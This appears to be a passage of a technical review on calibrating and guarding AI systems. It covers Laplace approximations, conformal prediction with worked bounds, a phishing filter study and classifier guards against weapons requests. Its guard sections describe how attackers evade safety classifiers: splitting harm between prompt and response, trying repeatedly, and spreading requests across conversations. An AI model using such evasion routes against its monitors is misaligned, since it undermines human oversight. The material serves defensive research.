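The best-known theorem about the method concerns networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces. If we multiply an input x by an ever larger number δ, the input eventually stays on one piece, where the logits change linearly with δ. Confidence then approaches 100% for almost any x, even if the scaled input is meaningless, and dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this.

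Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that a Gaussian over the weights puts a ceiling on this confidence when there are two classes. If only the last layer gets a Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ, then

lim (δ → ∞) confidence(δx) ≤ σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min(Σ)))

where λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction that the data pinned down most tightly. The ceiling exists because the logit's standard deviation grows in proportion to δ, just as the logit does, so their ratio levels off. A similar bound holds when every layer gets a Gaussian. Both results are about confidence computed with the probit formula.

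A ceiling below 100% can still be too high to be useful. For example, if ‖μ‖ is 10 and λ_min(Σ) is 0.01, the ceiling is σ(160), which equals 1 to more than 60 decimal places. More training data reduces λ_min(Σ), which raises the ceiling further.

Very little of this carries over to a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up by a factor of a thousand. A strange prompt is an unusual combination of ordinary tokens. Most transformers also rescale the final activation to a roughly fixed length before computing logits, so the logits can't grow without limit. Attention and the smooth functions in modern transformers break the flat-piece structure, and choosing the next token involves far more than two classes.

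The inequality behind the last-layer bound still holds, because it applies to any features that feed a yes-or-no output. But it then caps confidence on every input and gives no reason to expect lower confidence on unfamiliar ones.

The image experiments are also less conclusive than they appear. Kristiadi and colleagues fed random noise multiplied by 100 to a network trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Its average confidence was 98.9% without correction, 97.6% with temperature scaling and 50.6% with a last-layer Laplace approximation. But they had chosen the prior's variance using random noise as the example of unfamiliar input, and the Laplace approximation also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

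A more realistic test measured how well a ten-class network trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 95.8% without correction, 96.1% with temperature scaling and 96.4% with the last-layer approximation. There is no proof for more than two classes. The last-layer version failed on a network trained on handwritten digits, where average confidence on enlarged noise was 99.9%.

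### Tests on language models

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) made the method practical for language models by applying it only to a LoRA adapter. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, training about six million adapter weights, and then fitted a Gaussian to those weights using Kronecker factors. On the smallest set, Winogrande-small, which asks what a blank in a sentence refers to, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.312 to 0.021, while accuracy went from 67.4% to 67.3%. A diagonal version did not consistently improve calibration.

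That first comparison left out temperature scaling, which needs held-out data. Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, can choose its prior from the training set alone, which helps when labelled examples are scarce. When they set aside a fifth of the training data for both methods, the gap shrank. Laplace-LoRA had the lower ECE on five of the six sets, including 0.078 against 0.128 on Winogrande-small. The exception was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.046 against Laplace-LoRA's 0.075.

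Laplace-LoRA also reduced calibration error on unfamiliar subjects, but still left the model poorly calibrated. After being fine-tuned on elementary science, the model had an ECE of 0.352 on law questions without Laplace-LoRA and 0.247 with it.

Later results are worse. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared nine methods on newer Qwen3 models of several sizes. The ECEs on ARC-Challenge were:

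| Model size (parameters) | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.363 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.064 | 0.183 |
| 4 billion | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.319 |
| 8 billion | 0.079 | 0.028 | 0.429 |
| 14 billion | 0.057 | 0.019 | 0.457 |

At 14 billion parameters, the Laplace-LoRA version was right 90% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.457, so it must have been severely underconfident. An operator who sent its uncertain answers to a person would be sending many correct ones.

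The Fisher matrix is a likely reason the larger models do worse. For a yes-or-no question, an example's contribution to the matrix is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A model that is confident on nearly all its training examples therefore appears to have almost no curvature, as if the data had hardly constrained its weights. Samplawski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

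The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. With about 10,000 Winogrande training examples, Laplace-LoRA beat temperature scaling at all four model sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, scoring 0.023 against 0.058 at the largest. This is weak evidence for Laplace-LoRA, because temperature scaling was worse than no correction in all four cases, which suggests a poor fit or unrepresentative validation questions. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models via Stochastic Variational Subspace* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found the same inconsistency on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Laplace-LoRA cut the ECE on one set of science questions from 0.064 to 0.019 but raised it on ARC-Challenge from 0.101 to 0.379.

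Applying the approximation to only the last layer avoids much of the computation, but the benefit may be small. In *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, Di Sipio (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on CommonsenseQA and fitted a diagonal Gaussian to its final classification layer. Di Sipio reduced each question from five options to three to save time. When the model could decline to give its least confident answers, the Laplace approximation slightly raised its accuracy on the rest. Di Sipio calls the effect on calibration modest. The model was already fairly well calibrated without the approximation, which left little room for improvement.

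If an operator only wants calibrated multiple-choice answers, the 2026 benchmark results support collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature to it. The paper describes Bayesian methods as more promising when the model knows little about the subject and there are few training examples, but it recommends newer methods over Laplace-LoRA.

### Filtering generated images

The approximation has been more useful for ranking images than for calibrating language models. Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) fitted a diagonal Gaussian to the last-layer weights of such models. For each image, they drew five sets of weights from this Gaussian and reran the generator with each set, starting from the same noise. They measured how much the results differed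 in content, using a separate network that turns images into vectors. They kept the image generated with the original weights.

One experiment generated 12,000 images and discarded the 2,000 with the highest uncertainty. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image quality, compares generated images with real ones, and lower values are better. For one model, it was 9.46 after discarding images at random and 7.89 after discarding the uncertain ones. An earlier Laplace method that measured differences between pixels improved it only to 9.16, partly because it reacted to cluttered backgrounds. Discarding the uncertain images also made the remaining ones slightly less varied.

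Generating five extra images per output takes six times as much compute as generating the output alone. Jazbec and colleagues found that, with a second model, a single extra image made in half the usual number of steps kept most of the benefit and increased compute by 50%.

### Who can use it

The method needs the model's weights, their gradients and suitable training data, so a customer who sees only text or logits can't use it. Users of open-weight models usually lack the original training data, and curvature measured on other data may give a wrong estimate of uncertainty. Laplace-LoRA partly avoids this problem, because an operator who trains an adapter already has the adapter's training data. Any later change to the weights requires a new calculation.

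Yang and colleagues estimate that fitting the Gaussian adds about 1% to the time for fine-tuning and between 1% and 5% to the memory. Using it is harder, because the straight-line approximation needs fresh gradients for every new question. In their 2025 paper, Samplawski and colleagues could not run Laplace-LoRA for a 32-billion-parameter model on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor, even with 8-bit weights and one question at a time. The largest model in their 2026 benchmark had 14 billion parameters, compared with the trillion or more that they attribute to leading models. These language-model tests also used short questions with fixed answer options, so they provide little evidence about long answers or an agent's plans.

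A company that runs a leading model could restrict the calculation to the last layer, but with activations of 8,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even that layer has 800 million weights. A yes-or-no classifier that reads the same activations needs only about 8,000 weights. An ordinary laptop can store and invert its exact Hessian, which has about 64 million entries.

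## Bounding the error rate with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a frozen model's single answer with a set of answers, just large enough that a chosen share of the sets, such as 90%, contain the right one. Temperature scaling and Laplace approximations are meant to make a model's probabilities more accurate, but only testing shows how well they work. The conformal bound holds even when those probabilities are badly wrong, but it applies only to the average over many questions, and only when future questions resemble those in the calibration set.

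### The algorithm

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of n questions, like the one used to fit a temperature. The operator picks an acceptable miss rate α and then follows five steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is high when answer y looks wrong for question x. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives y.
2. Compute the score of the right answer to each calibration question.
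3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Work out k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q.
5. For each new question, return every answer whose score is at or below q.

With 500 calibration questions and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.83. The wrapper then returns every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.17. If four options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, it returns the first two. If one option has 0.95, it returns only that one. If six options are almost equally likely, none reaches 0.17 and the set is empty.

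When k is larger than n, there is no k-th score, so the wrapper has to return every possible answer. This happens with fewer than 9 calibration questions at α = 0.1 and with fewer than 99 at α = 0.01.

The bound holds for any score, but a poor score makes the sets useless. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the extreme case of a score that is random noise. Each set is then a random sample of the possible answers and has to include about 90% of them to reach 90% coverage. The score in step 1 gives the smallest sets on average, but those sets tend to miss the correct answer too often on hard kinds of question. An alternative, adaptive prediction sets, spreads the misses more evenly by adding up the model's probabilities from the most likely answer down to y.

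### Why the bound holds

The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Questions drawn independently from a single source are exchangeable. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of the right answers to the calibration questions, and let sₙ₊₁ be the score of the right answer to the new question, which the operator doesn't know. Assume that no two scores are equal.

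By exchangeability, sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so

P(sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

If sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest scores, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it. The k-th smallest calibration score, q, is then above it, so the right answer passes the threshold and appears in the set. The converse also holds, so the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1). For 500 calibration questions, that is 451/501, or 90.02%. Ties between scores can only increase the coverage. The argument does not depend on how the model works or how accurate it is.

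### How much coverage varies

The figure of 90.02% is an average over calibration sets as well as questions. An operator has only one calibration set, and the true coverage with that set may be higher or lower than the average. If the questions are independent and the scores have no ties, the true coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, which here is Beta(451, 50). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its variance as about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so with 500 questions the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points.

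| Calibration questions | Threshold at α = 0.1 | Range that contains the true coverage for 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91st smallest score | 84.8% to 94.5% |
| 500 | 451st | 87.7% to 92.1% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 88.4% to 91.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,001st | 89.5% to 90.5% |

With 500 questions, nearly half of all calibration sets give a true coverage below 90%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail of the coverage distribution determines how often an operator gets a bad set. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes.

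An operator who wants protection against an unlucky calibration sample can use a stricter bound, one that holds with a stated confidence. For example, Gao set an alarm above the highest of 59 harmless scores. By the rank argument, the alarm's average false-positive rate is at most 1/60, or 1.7%, but Gao could claim with 95% confidence only that the rate was at most 5%.

### Sampling several responses

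A chat assistant can produce far more responses than any wrapper could list and score. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) therefore samples responses one at a time, adding them to a set until it probably contains an acceptable one. The procedure discards a response if it is too similar to one already in the set or if the model gave it too low a probability. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

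This leaves three thresholds to choose, for similarity, quality and stopping. Quach and colleagues choose them with Learn Then Test, a method that treats every combination of thresholds as a hypothesis. For each combination, they count the calibration prompts for which the set contained no acceptable response. If the true failure rate were as high as the limit ε, the chance of so few failures would be at most

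p = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ number of failures)

A small p is evidence that the true failure rate is below ε. With 500 prompts and ε = 0.1, a single combination passes at the 5% level if it has 38 failures or fewer, compared with the 50 expected at a 10% failure rate. Testing many combinations requires a stricter standard, because each additional test makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If no combination passes, the system declines the task. If one does, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of future sets will contain an acceptable response.

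In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's own probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those from a rule that only counted samples. But a doctor who receives five versions of an X-ray report still has to work out which one is right.

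### Deleting doubtful claims

For long answers, it is often more useful to return one response with the doubtful parts removed. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) builds on the fact that a vaguer statement is easier to get right. For example, Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky, so "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is also true. The method uses a language model to break a response into separate claims, gives each claim a confidence score and deletes every claim that scores below a threshold.

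To set the threshold, they take each calibration response, find the lowest cut-off at which all its surviving claims are true, and then take the k-th smallest of these cut-offs. Suppose a response makes four claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the third is false. Its cut-off has to be just above 0.6, which also deletes the true claim at 0.4.

With GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on short factual questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims in the outputs.

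Medical questions were much harder in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024). With a 90% target, Mohri and Hashimoto's score kept an average of only 24% of claims. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by learning a better combination of four scores. They also let the target vary from prompt to prompt, so that most responses kept at least 70% of their claims. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine lost nearly all its text at the 90% level but kept almost everything at 63%, the level the adaptive method chose. The levels this method reported, mostly between 50% and 85%, matched how often the responses were free of errors. A 63% chance that medical advice contains no false claim is useful for a reader to know, but it is a weak safeguard.

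Deleting claims can also damage the remaining text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that filtered responses are often incomplete or unhelpful, and that a language model asked to repair them may add new false claims. Its method instead samples whole responses from the region where confidence is high. In mathematical arguments, a later step may also make no sense without an earlier one that the filter removed. One remedy, coherent factuality, graphs which claims depend on which and filters them so that the remaining argument is still coherent. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this requires the true dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice.

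### Bounding other kinds of error

Missing the right answer is only one kind of error. Suppose a system marks passages of a document that contain personal data, and the loss for each document is the share of such passages that it fails to mark. Conformal risk control can keep the average of this loss, or of any other bounded loss, below α. It needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases, so that the loss never rises with λ. If B is the largest possible loss and R(λ) is the average loss on n calibration documents, the operator picks the smallest λ for which

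(n/(n + 1)) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term accounts for the worst possible loss on the next document. With 1,000 documents, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss must be at most 0.0991.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves the bound by considering a hypothetical operator who also knows the next document's loss and picks the smallest setting λ′ that brings the average loss over all n + 1 documents down to α. That choice treats every document alike, so the expected loss on the next one is at most α. The real operator assumes the worst about the next document and therefore chooses a λ at least as cautious as λ′, which cannot increase the loss. If the loss is 1 when a set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

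Some important losses, such as the error rate among the questions a system chooses to answer, can rise as the system becomes more cautious, because a stricter threshold may remove more right answers than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning that one extra example barely changes the chosen setting. Using a loss that only falls as caution increases is one way to ensure stability. Learn Then Test can also handle losses that rise and fall.

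Operators can easily confuse the error rate of the software's actions with coverage, the share of conformal sets that contain the right answer. Suppose the software acts only when a set contains a single answer. At 90% coverage, 10 of 100 sets miss the right answer. If 50 of the 100 sets contain a single answer and 8 of the 10 misses are among them, 8 of the software's 50 actions are wrong, an error rate of 16%.

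### Deciding which emails to block

The same rank argument can limit false alarms. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to email filters that give each message a suspicion score s(x). Their calibration set contains 2,000 emails, all legitimate. A new email gets a conformal p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration emails with a score of at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

If nine legitimate emails look at least as suspicious as the new one, p is 10/2,001, or just under 0.005. By exchangeability, a legitimate email gets a p-value of α or less at most a share α of the time. (The p-value is not the probability that the email is legitimate, which also depends on how common phishing is.) ConformalGuard uses it to choose an action:

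| p-value | Action |
|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Let the email through |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.10 | Send it to an analyst |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | Send it to a specialist |
| 0.005 or below | Block it automatically, in a way that staff can reverse |

At most 10% of legitimate emails should therefore reach an analyst or any stricter step, and at most 0.5% should be blocked automatically.

Bista and colleagues compared conformal thresholds with thresholds tuned on a separate validation set, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. They used 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails.

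| Model | False positives, tuned threshold | False positives, conformal | Recall, tuned threshold | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the conformal threshold lowered the false-positive rate from 0.040 to 0.008, below the target, and reduced recall by 6.3 percentage points. GPT-4o lost so much recall that Bista and colleagues would reject it for this use.

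Both chat models gave coarse scores. When asked for the probability that an email was phishing, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. Hundreds of emails can share a value, and a threshold has to treat them all the same way. Temperature scaling can't separate tied emails, so it led to exactly the same decisions as the tuned threshold. Averaging three samples of GPT-4o's score for each email raised conformal recall from 28.5% with one random sample to 73.2%, at a false-positive rate of about 0.5% in both cases.

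Tied scores may also explain much of Claude's improvement. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so a 1% target allowed about 17 false positives. A threshold whose real false-positive rate was 4% would produce about 68, far more than chance would explain. Most likely, the 1% cut-off fell on a score that many emails shared, and the tuned rule flagged them all. A tuned threshold that handled ties strictly might have done as well. Bista and colleagues say that conformal calibration doesn't improve the ranking of emails, and that a raw threshold chosen with hindsight could match it.

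The BERT results give a fairer estimate of what an operator might gain. If 2% of emails are phishing, the conformal threshold reduces false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, with almost no change in recall. These numbers come from old public collections in which about 71% of the unwanted emails are ordinary spam.

### Averages can hide a failing group

Like calibration, coverage is an average, so it can be lower for some groups than for others. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system whose sets always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. Cherian and colleagues found a smaller disparity in filtered text, which was less reliable on subjects that were probably under-represented in the model's training data.

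No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual prompt without strong assumptions or uselessly large sets. Coverage is easier to guarantee for groups of prompts. An operator who can recognise a group in advance can calibrate a separate threshold for it, and the original proof then applies within the group. This requires more labelled data. If 50 of the 500 calibration questions come from one group, the standard deviation of that group's coverage is about 4 percentage points. Cherian and colleagues' method fits thresholds for several groups together, and *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the threshold depend on the prompt.

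Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that a bound on the average error for a whole action can also hide rare failures in one part of it, such as the recipient field of an email. When an AI agent sends an email, a web page it has read may legitimately affect the body but should never decide the recipient. The researchers therefore give each kind of field its own threshold and error budget. In tests with six language models on two benchmarks of attacks on agents, this method kept to the separate budgets more consistently than the other methods tested.

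### A bound does not improve the model

A wrapper can always reach its target error rate by returning more answers or fewer claims. If the model has little relevant knowledge, the wrapper may return a set containing five of six options or filter out every claim, and either output satisfies the guarantee.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how often a system must decline to answer. If its average loss is μ, the target for the answers it does give is α and the largest possible loss is M, then any method that makes no assumptions about the data must decline at least this share:

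(μ − α) / (M − α)

If a model is wrong 30% of the time and the target error rate is 10%, the system must decline at least 0.2/0.9, or 22%, of questions. This assumes a perfect score, meaning the system declines only questions it would have got wrong. Out of 100 questions, it would decline about 22 and get about 8 of the other 78 wrong. Real scores don't separate right and wrong answers perfectly, so the system has to decline more.

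A better score reduces the waste, as it did in Cherian and colleagues' medical tests. If even the minimum is too high for the product, the operator needs a better model or a less demanding target. Kotte recommends checking this before calibrating.

### The labels decide what counts as an error

Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem works with any definition of a true claim, whether the judges are domain experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker. The bound therefore applies to the judges' verdicts, which can be wrong.

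Some of these experiments use loose definitions of correctness. Quach and colleagues accepted a news summary if its word overlap with a human summary reached 0.35 on a standard scale. They accepted an X-ray report if an automated labeller gave it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a claim counts as correct if an automated factuality score passes a fixed threshold. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses an automated verifier, in a test with 60 questions.

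If an automated judge is used to bound the rate of responses with a false claim at 10%, but it also passes bad responses in another 5% of cases, the true rate could be 15%. To account for this, an operator can have experts check a random sample of the judge's verdicts and add the rate of such mistakes to the bound, with a margin for sampling error. The bound still doesn't cover failures outside the definition of an error, such as a response that makes only true claims but leaves out a warning the patient needed.

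### Attackers choose their inputs

Exchangeability fails when someone searches for inputs that the system gets wrong. How much this matters depends on what the bound covers. In ConformalGuard, a criminal who rewrites a phishing email may get it past the filter, but the bound on false alarms still holds because it concerns only legitimate emails. However, Bista and colleagues warn that an attacker could break that bound by planting messages in the calibration set or changing what legitimate email looks like.

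A bound on missed attacks is much less reliable. An operator might calibrate a guard to miss at most 10% of known jailbreaks, but attackers will look for jailbreaks unlike those in the calibration set. They can also keep trying, and even if each attempt had only an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Operators usually respond by testing against attackers who adapt and then recalibrating, but attackers can change tactics again afterwards. Rahman and colleagues' thresholds for separate fields kept to their budgets fairly well under adaptive attacks, though the formal guarantee applies only under exchangeability or after recalibration. Operators can reasonably rely on conformal bounds for false alarms on ordinary traffic, but they should treat the figure for missed attacks as a measurement on known attacks.

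### When the inputs change

Traffic also changes without any attacker, as new customers arrive or people start asking about new subjects. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate Enron emails and tested it on another public collection, its false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of the intended 1%. GPT-4o's rate reached 1.7% when the two collections were swapped, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed below 1% both ways. In theory, the rate can exceed its target by at most the total variation distance between the old and new emails (the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources), but operators rarely know that distance.

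If an operator knows how the mix of questions has changed, weighted conformal prediction can correct for it. Each calibration question gets the weight

w(x) = (probability of x in the new traffic) / (probability of x in the calibration set)

Suppose Welsh questions go from 10% of traffic to 50%. Each Welsh calibration question gets a weight of 5, and each English one a weight of 0.56. The threshold becomes the lowest score such that the calibration questions scoring at or below it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new question, whose score is treated as infinite. This restores the guarantee, provided the weights are right and the same questions still have the same answers.

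The weights are very hard to estimate for text because almost every prompt is unique. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones and use its output to estimate the weights. A very unusual prompt could get so much weight that the prediction set would have to include every answer, so they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the calibration prompts.

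Lin and colleagues tested this with 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With standard conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and for several models more than half the pairs fell short. Weighting raised every model's median coverage and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger and did not bring every pair up to 90%. The theorem behind it lowers the guaranteed coverage by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between subjects, which an operator can't measure without labels from the new subject. The method also needs a batch of new prompts, though not their answers.

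Often the kinds of traffic stay the same and only their proportions change. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability λₖ that an input belongs to each known kind k. If nₖ calibration examples belong to kind k and mₖ(q) of them have scores of at most q, the threshold is the smallest q for which

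Σₖ λₖ mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The method guarantees coverage if the classifier is perfect, or if its errors average out in a suitable way within each mix of traffic. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 mixes of ImageNet photographs from 26 categories, with a coverage target of 95%. It reached the target in every mix, while standard conformal prediction fell short in some. Calibrating for the hardest category also reached the target, but it made the prediction sets much larger than necessary.

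A version that needs no category labels gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. It reached the target in most of the mixes. Wang and colleagues also used it to detect false answers from Llama-3-8B on a varying mix of trivia and mathematics questions. Standard calibration caught about the intended share of false answers on average, but that share varied much more across mixes than it did with the weighted version. None of these methods helps with a kind of question missing from the calibration set.

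Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested small language models that choose from a list of options under a broader range of changes. These included new subjects, reworded lists, different proportions of right answers and requests that fit none of the options. They aimed to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%. A rule that answered only when a conformal set contained a single option exceeded that limit in 9 to 14 of 27 tests. A rule based on a score trained to predict the model's errors, with a threshold set by Learn Then Test, exceeded it in only 3 to 5 tests. The comparison is partly unfair, because conformal sets bound coverage and not the error rate among answered questions. Using a more cautious threshold for unusual inputs made little difference.

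Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes that the calibration data didn't include. Khosravi (2026) notes in *Conformal Selective Acting* that adjusting the threshold as labels arrive typically bounds only the long-run average. An operator therefore has to keep labelling a sample of recent traffic and checking the error rate on it. The operator also has to recalibrate after any change to the model or its settings, because such a change can reduce coverage even when the traffic stays the same.

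## Blocking harmful exchanges with classifiers that read text

Text guards are classifiers that check a model's prompts and responses against a written policy. Companies use them largely to stop attackers, and conformal bounds are least reliable against attackers. Developers usually report measurements of a guard's performance instead of a bound, but they can train the guard on known attacks and retrain it when new ones appear.

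### From a written policy to a blocked request

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The process has five steps:

1. Write a policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
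2. Generate training examples. A language model without refusal training writes prompts and responses for every category in the policy. Other software translates and paraphrases them, and a model writes new jailbreak attempts.
3. Fine-tune a language model on these examples, plus a pool of ordinary harmless text, to predict whether a text is harmful.
4. Choose the score above which the guard flags a text.
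5. Decide what happens to flagged text.

Synthetic examples are useful because real requests for help with weapons are too rare for a company to collect thousands of them quickly. They also make the classifier easier to update, since the company can generate new training data when the policy changes. The list of permitted content is as important as the list of restricted content, because without it the classifier blocks too many harmless requests on related subjects.

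Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses. They kept only the combinations that met limits on false positives. For example, a combination could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Of these, they chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks. The limits are a business decision about how many harmless requests the company is willing to refuse.

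When a classifier mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, the effect depends on how the system responds. Blocking the request leaves the user without an answer, flagging it for review takes up staff time, and rerouting it to a weaker model gives the user a somewhat worse answer. Rerouting is the least disruptive option, but it makes sense only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous capability.

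### Reading the prompt, the response or the whole exchange

| What the guard reads | When it can act | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Before the model answers | Requests that turn out to be harmful only once the model answers |
| The response | While the model is writing | Text whose meaning depends on the prompt |
| The whole exchange | At both points | Harm spread over several conversations |

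Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so a guard on responses can't wait for the end. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to estimate, after every token, the probability that the full response will be harmful. If y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, the training loss is

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ −[y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)]

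The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, which helps keep the classifier from overfitting. The second term penalises wrong estimates at every token.

Early in training, pₜ is the classifier's score at token t. It gradually becomes the highest score up to that token, because stopping a response is irreversible. If the scores for four tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.30 and the threshold is 0.6, the response ends at the third token, even though the fourth score is below the threshold. A longer response therefore has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

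If one classifier reads only the prompt and another reads only the response, they can miss text that is harmful only when the two are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this weakness. They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads the response alongside it. This took about 50% more computing power than the pair, because a larger model had to read the responses.

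Jailbreaks that get past a guard often make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two known jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two jailbreak scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Even an exchange classifier can't detect a pattern that appears only across many separate requests. For its most capable models, Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days to look for such patterns afterwards. It also uses the stored traffic to find false alarms.

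### Learning a policy or reading it

Constitutional Classifiers learn their policy during training, so changing the policy means retraining them. Other guards take the policy as input each time they run, so a developer can change the rules by editing a document. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models released in October 2025, takes a developer's written policy and the text to be checked, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict.

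This flexibility suits an operator whose rules change often or who has few labelled examples. The drawback is that each check takes more computation, since the guard has to process the policy and write out its reasoning. Any ordinary chat model can do the same job with a suitable prompt, though some flag far too much harmless content, as Llama-3.1-8B did in Hu's moderation test.

Sharma and colleagues compared prompted and trained classifiers for blocking chemical weapons content. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a guard with instructions alone, with instructions to reason first, or with 32 worked examples. Their trained classifiers, based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks than any of the prompted versions, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. The comparison somewhat favours training, because the classifiers had been trained on the same policy and many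 related attacks. It also predates guards trained specifically to apply written policies, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

An operator can use a guard that reads a written policy while the rules are still changing, then, once they settle, use its verdicts to train a classifier that costs less to run. The classifier will copy any systematic mistakes in the verdicts, so people should check a sample of them before training.

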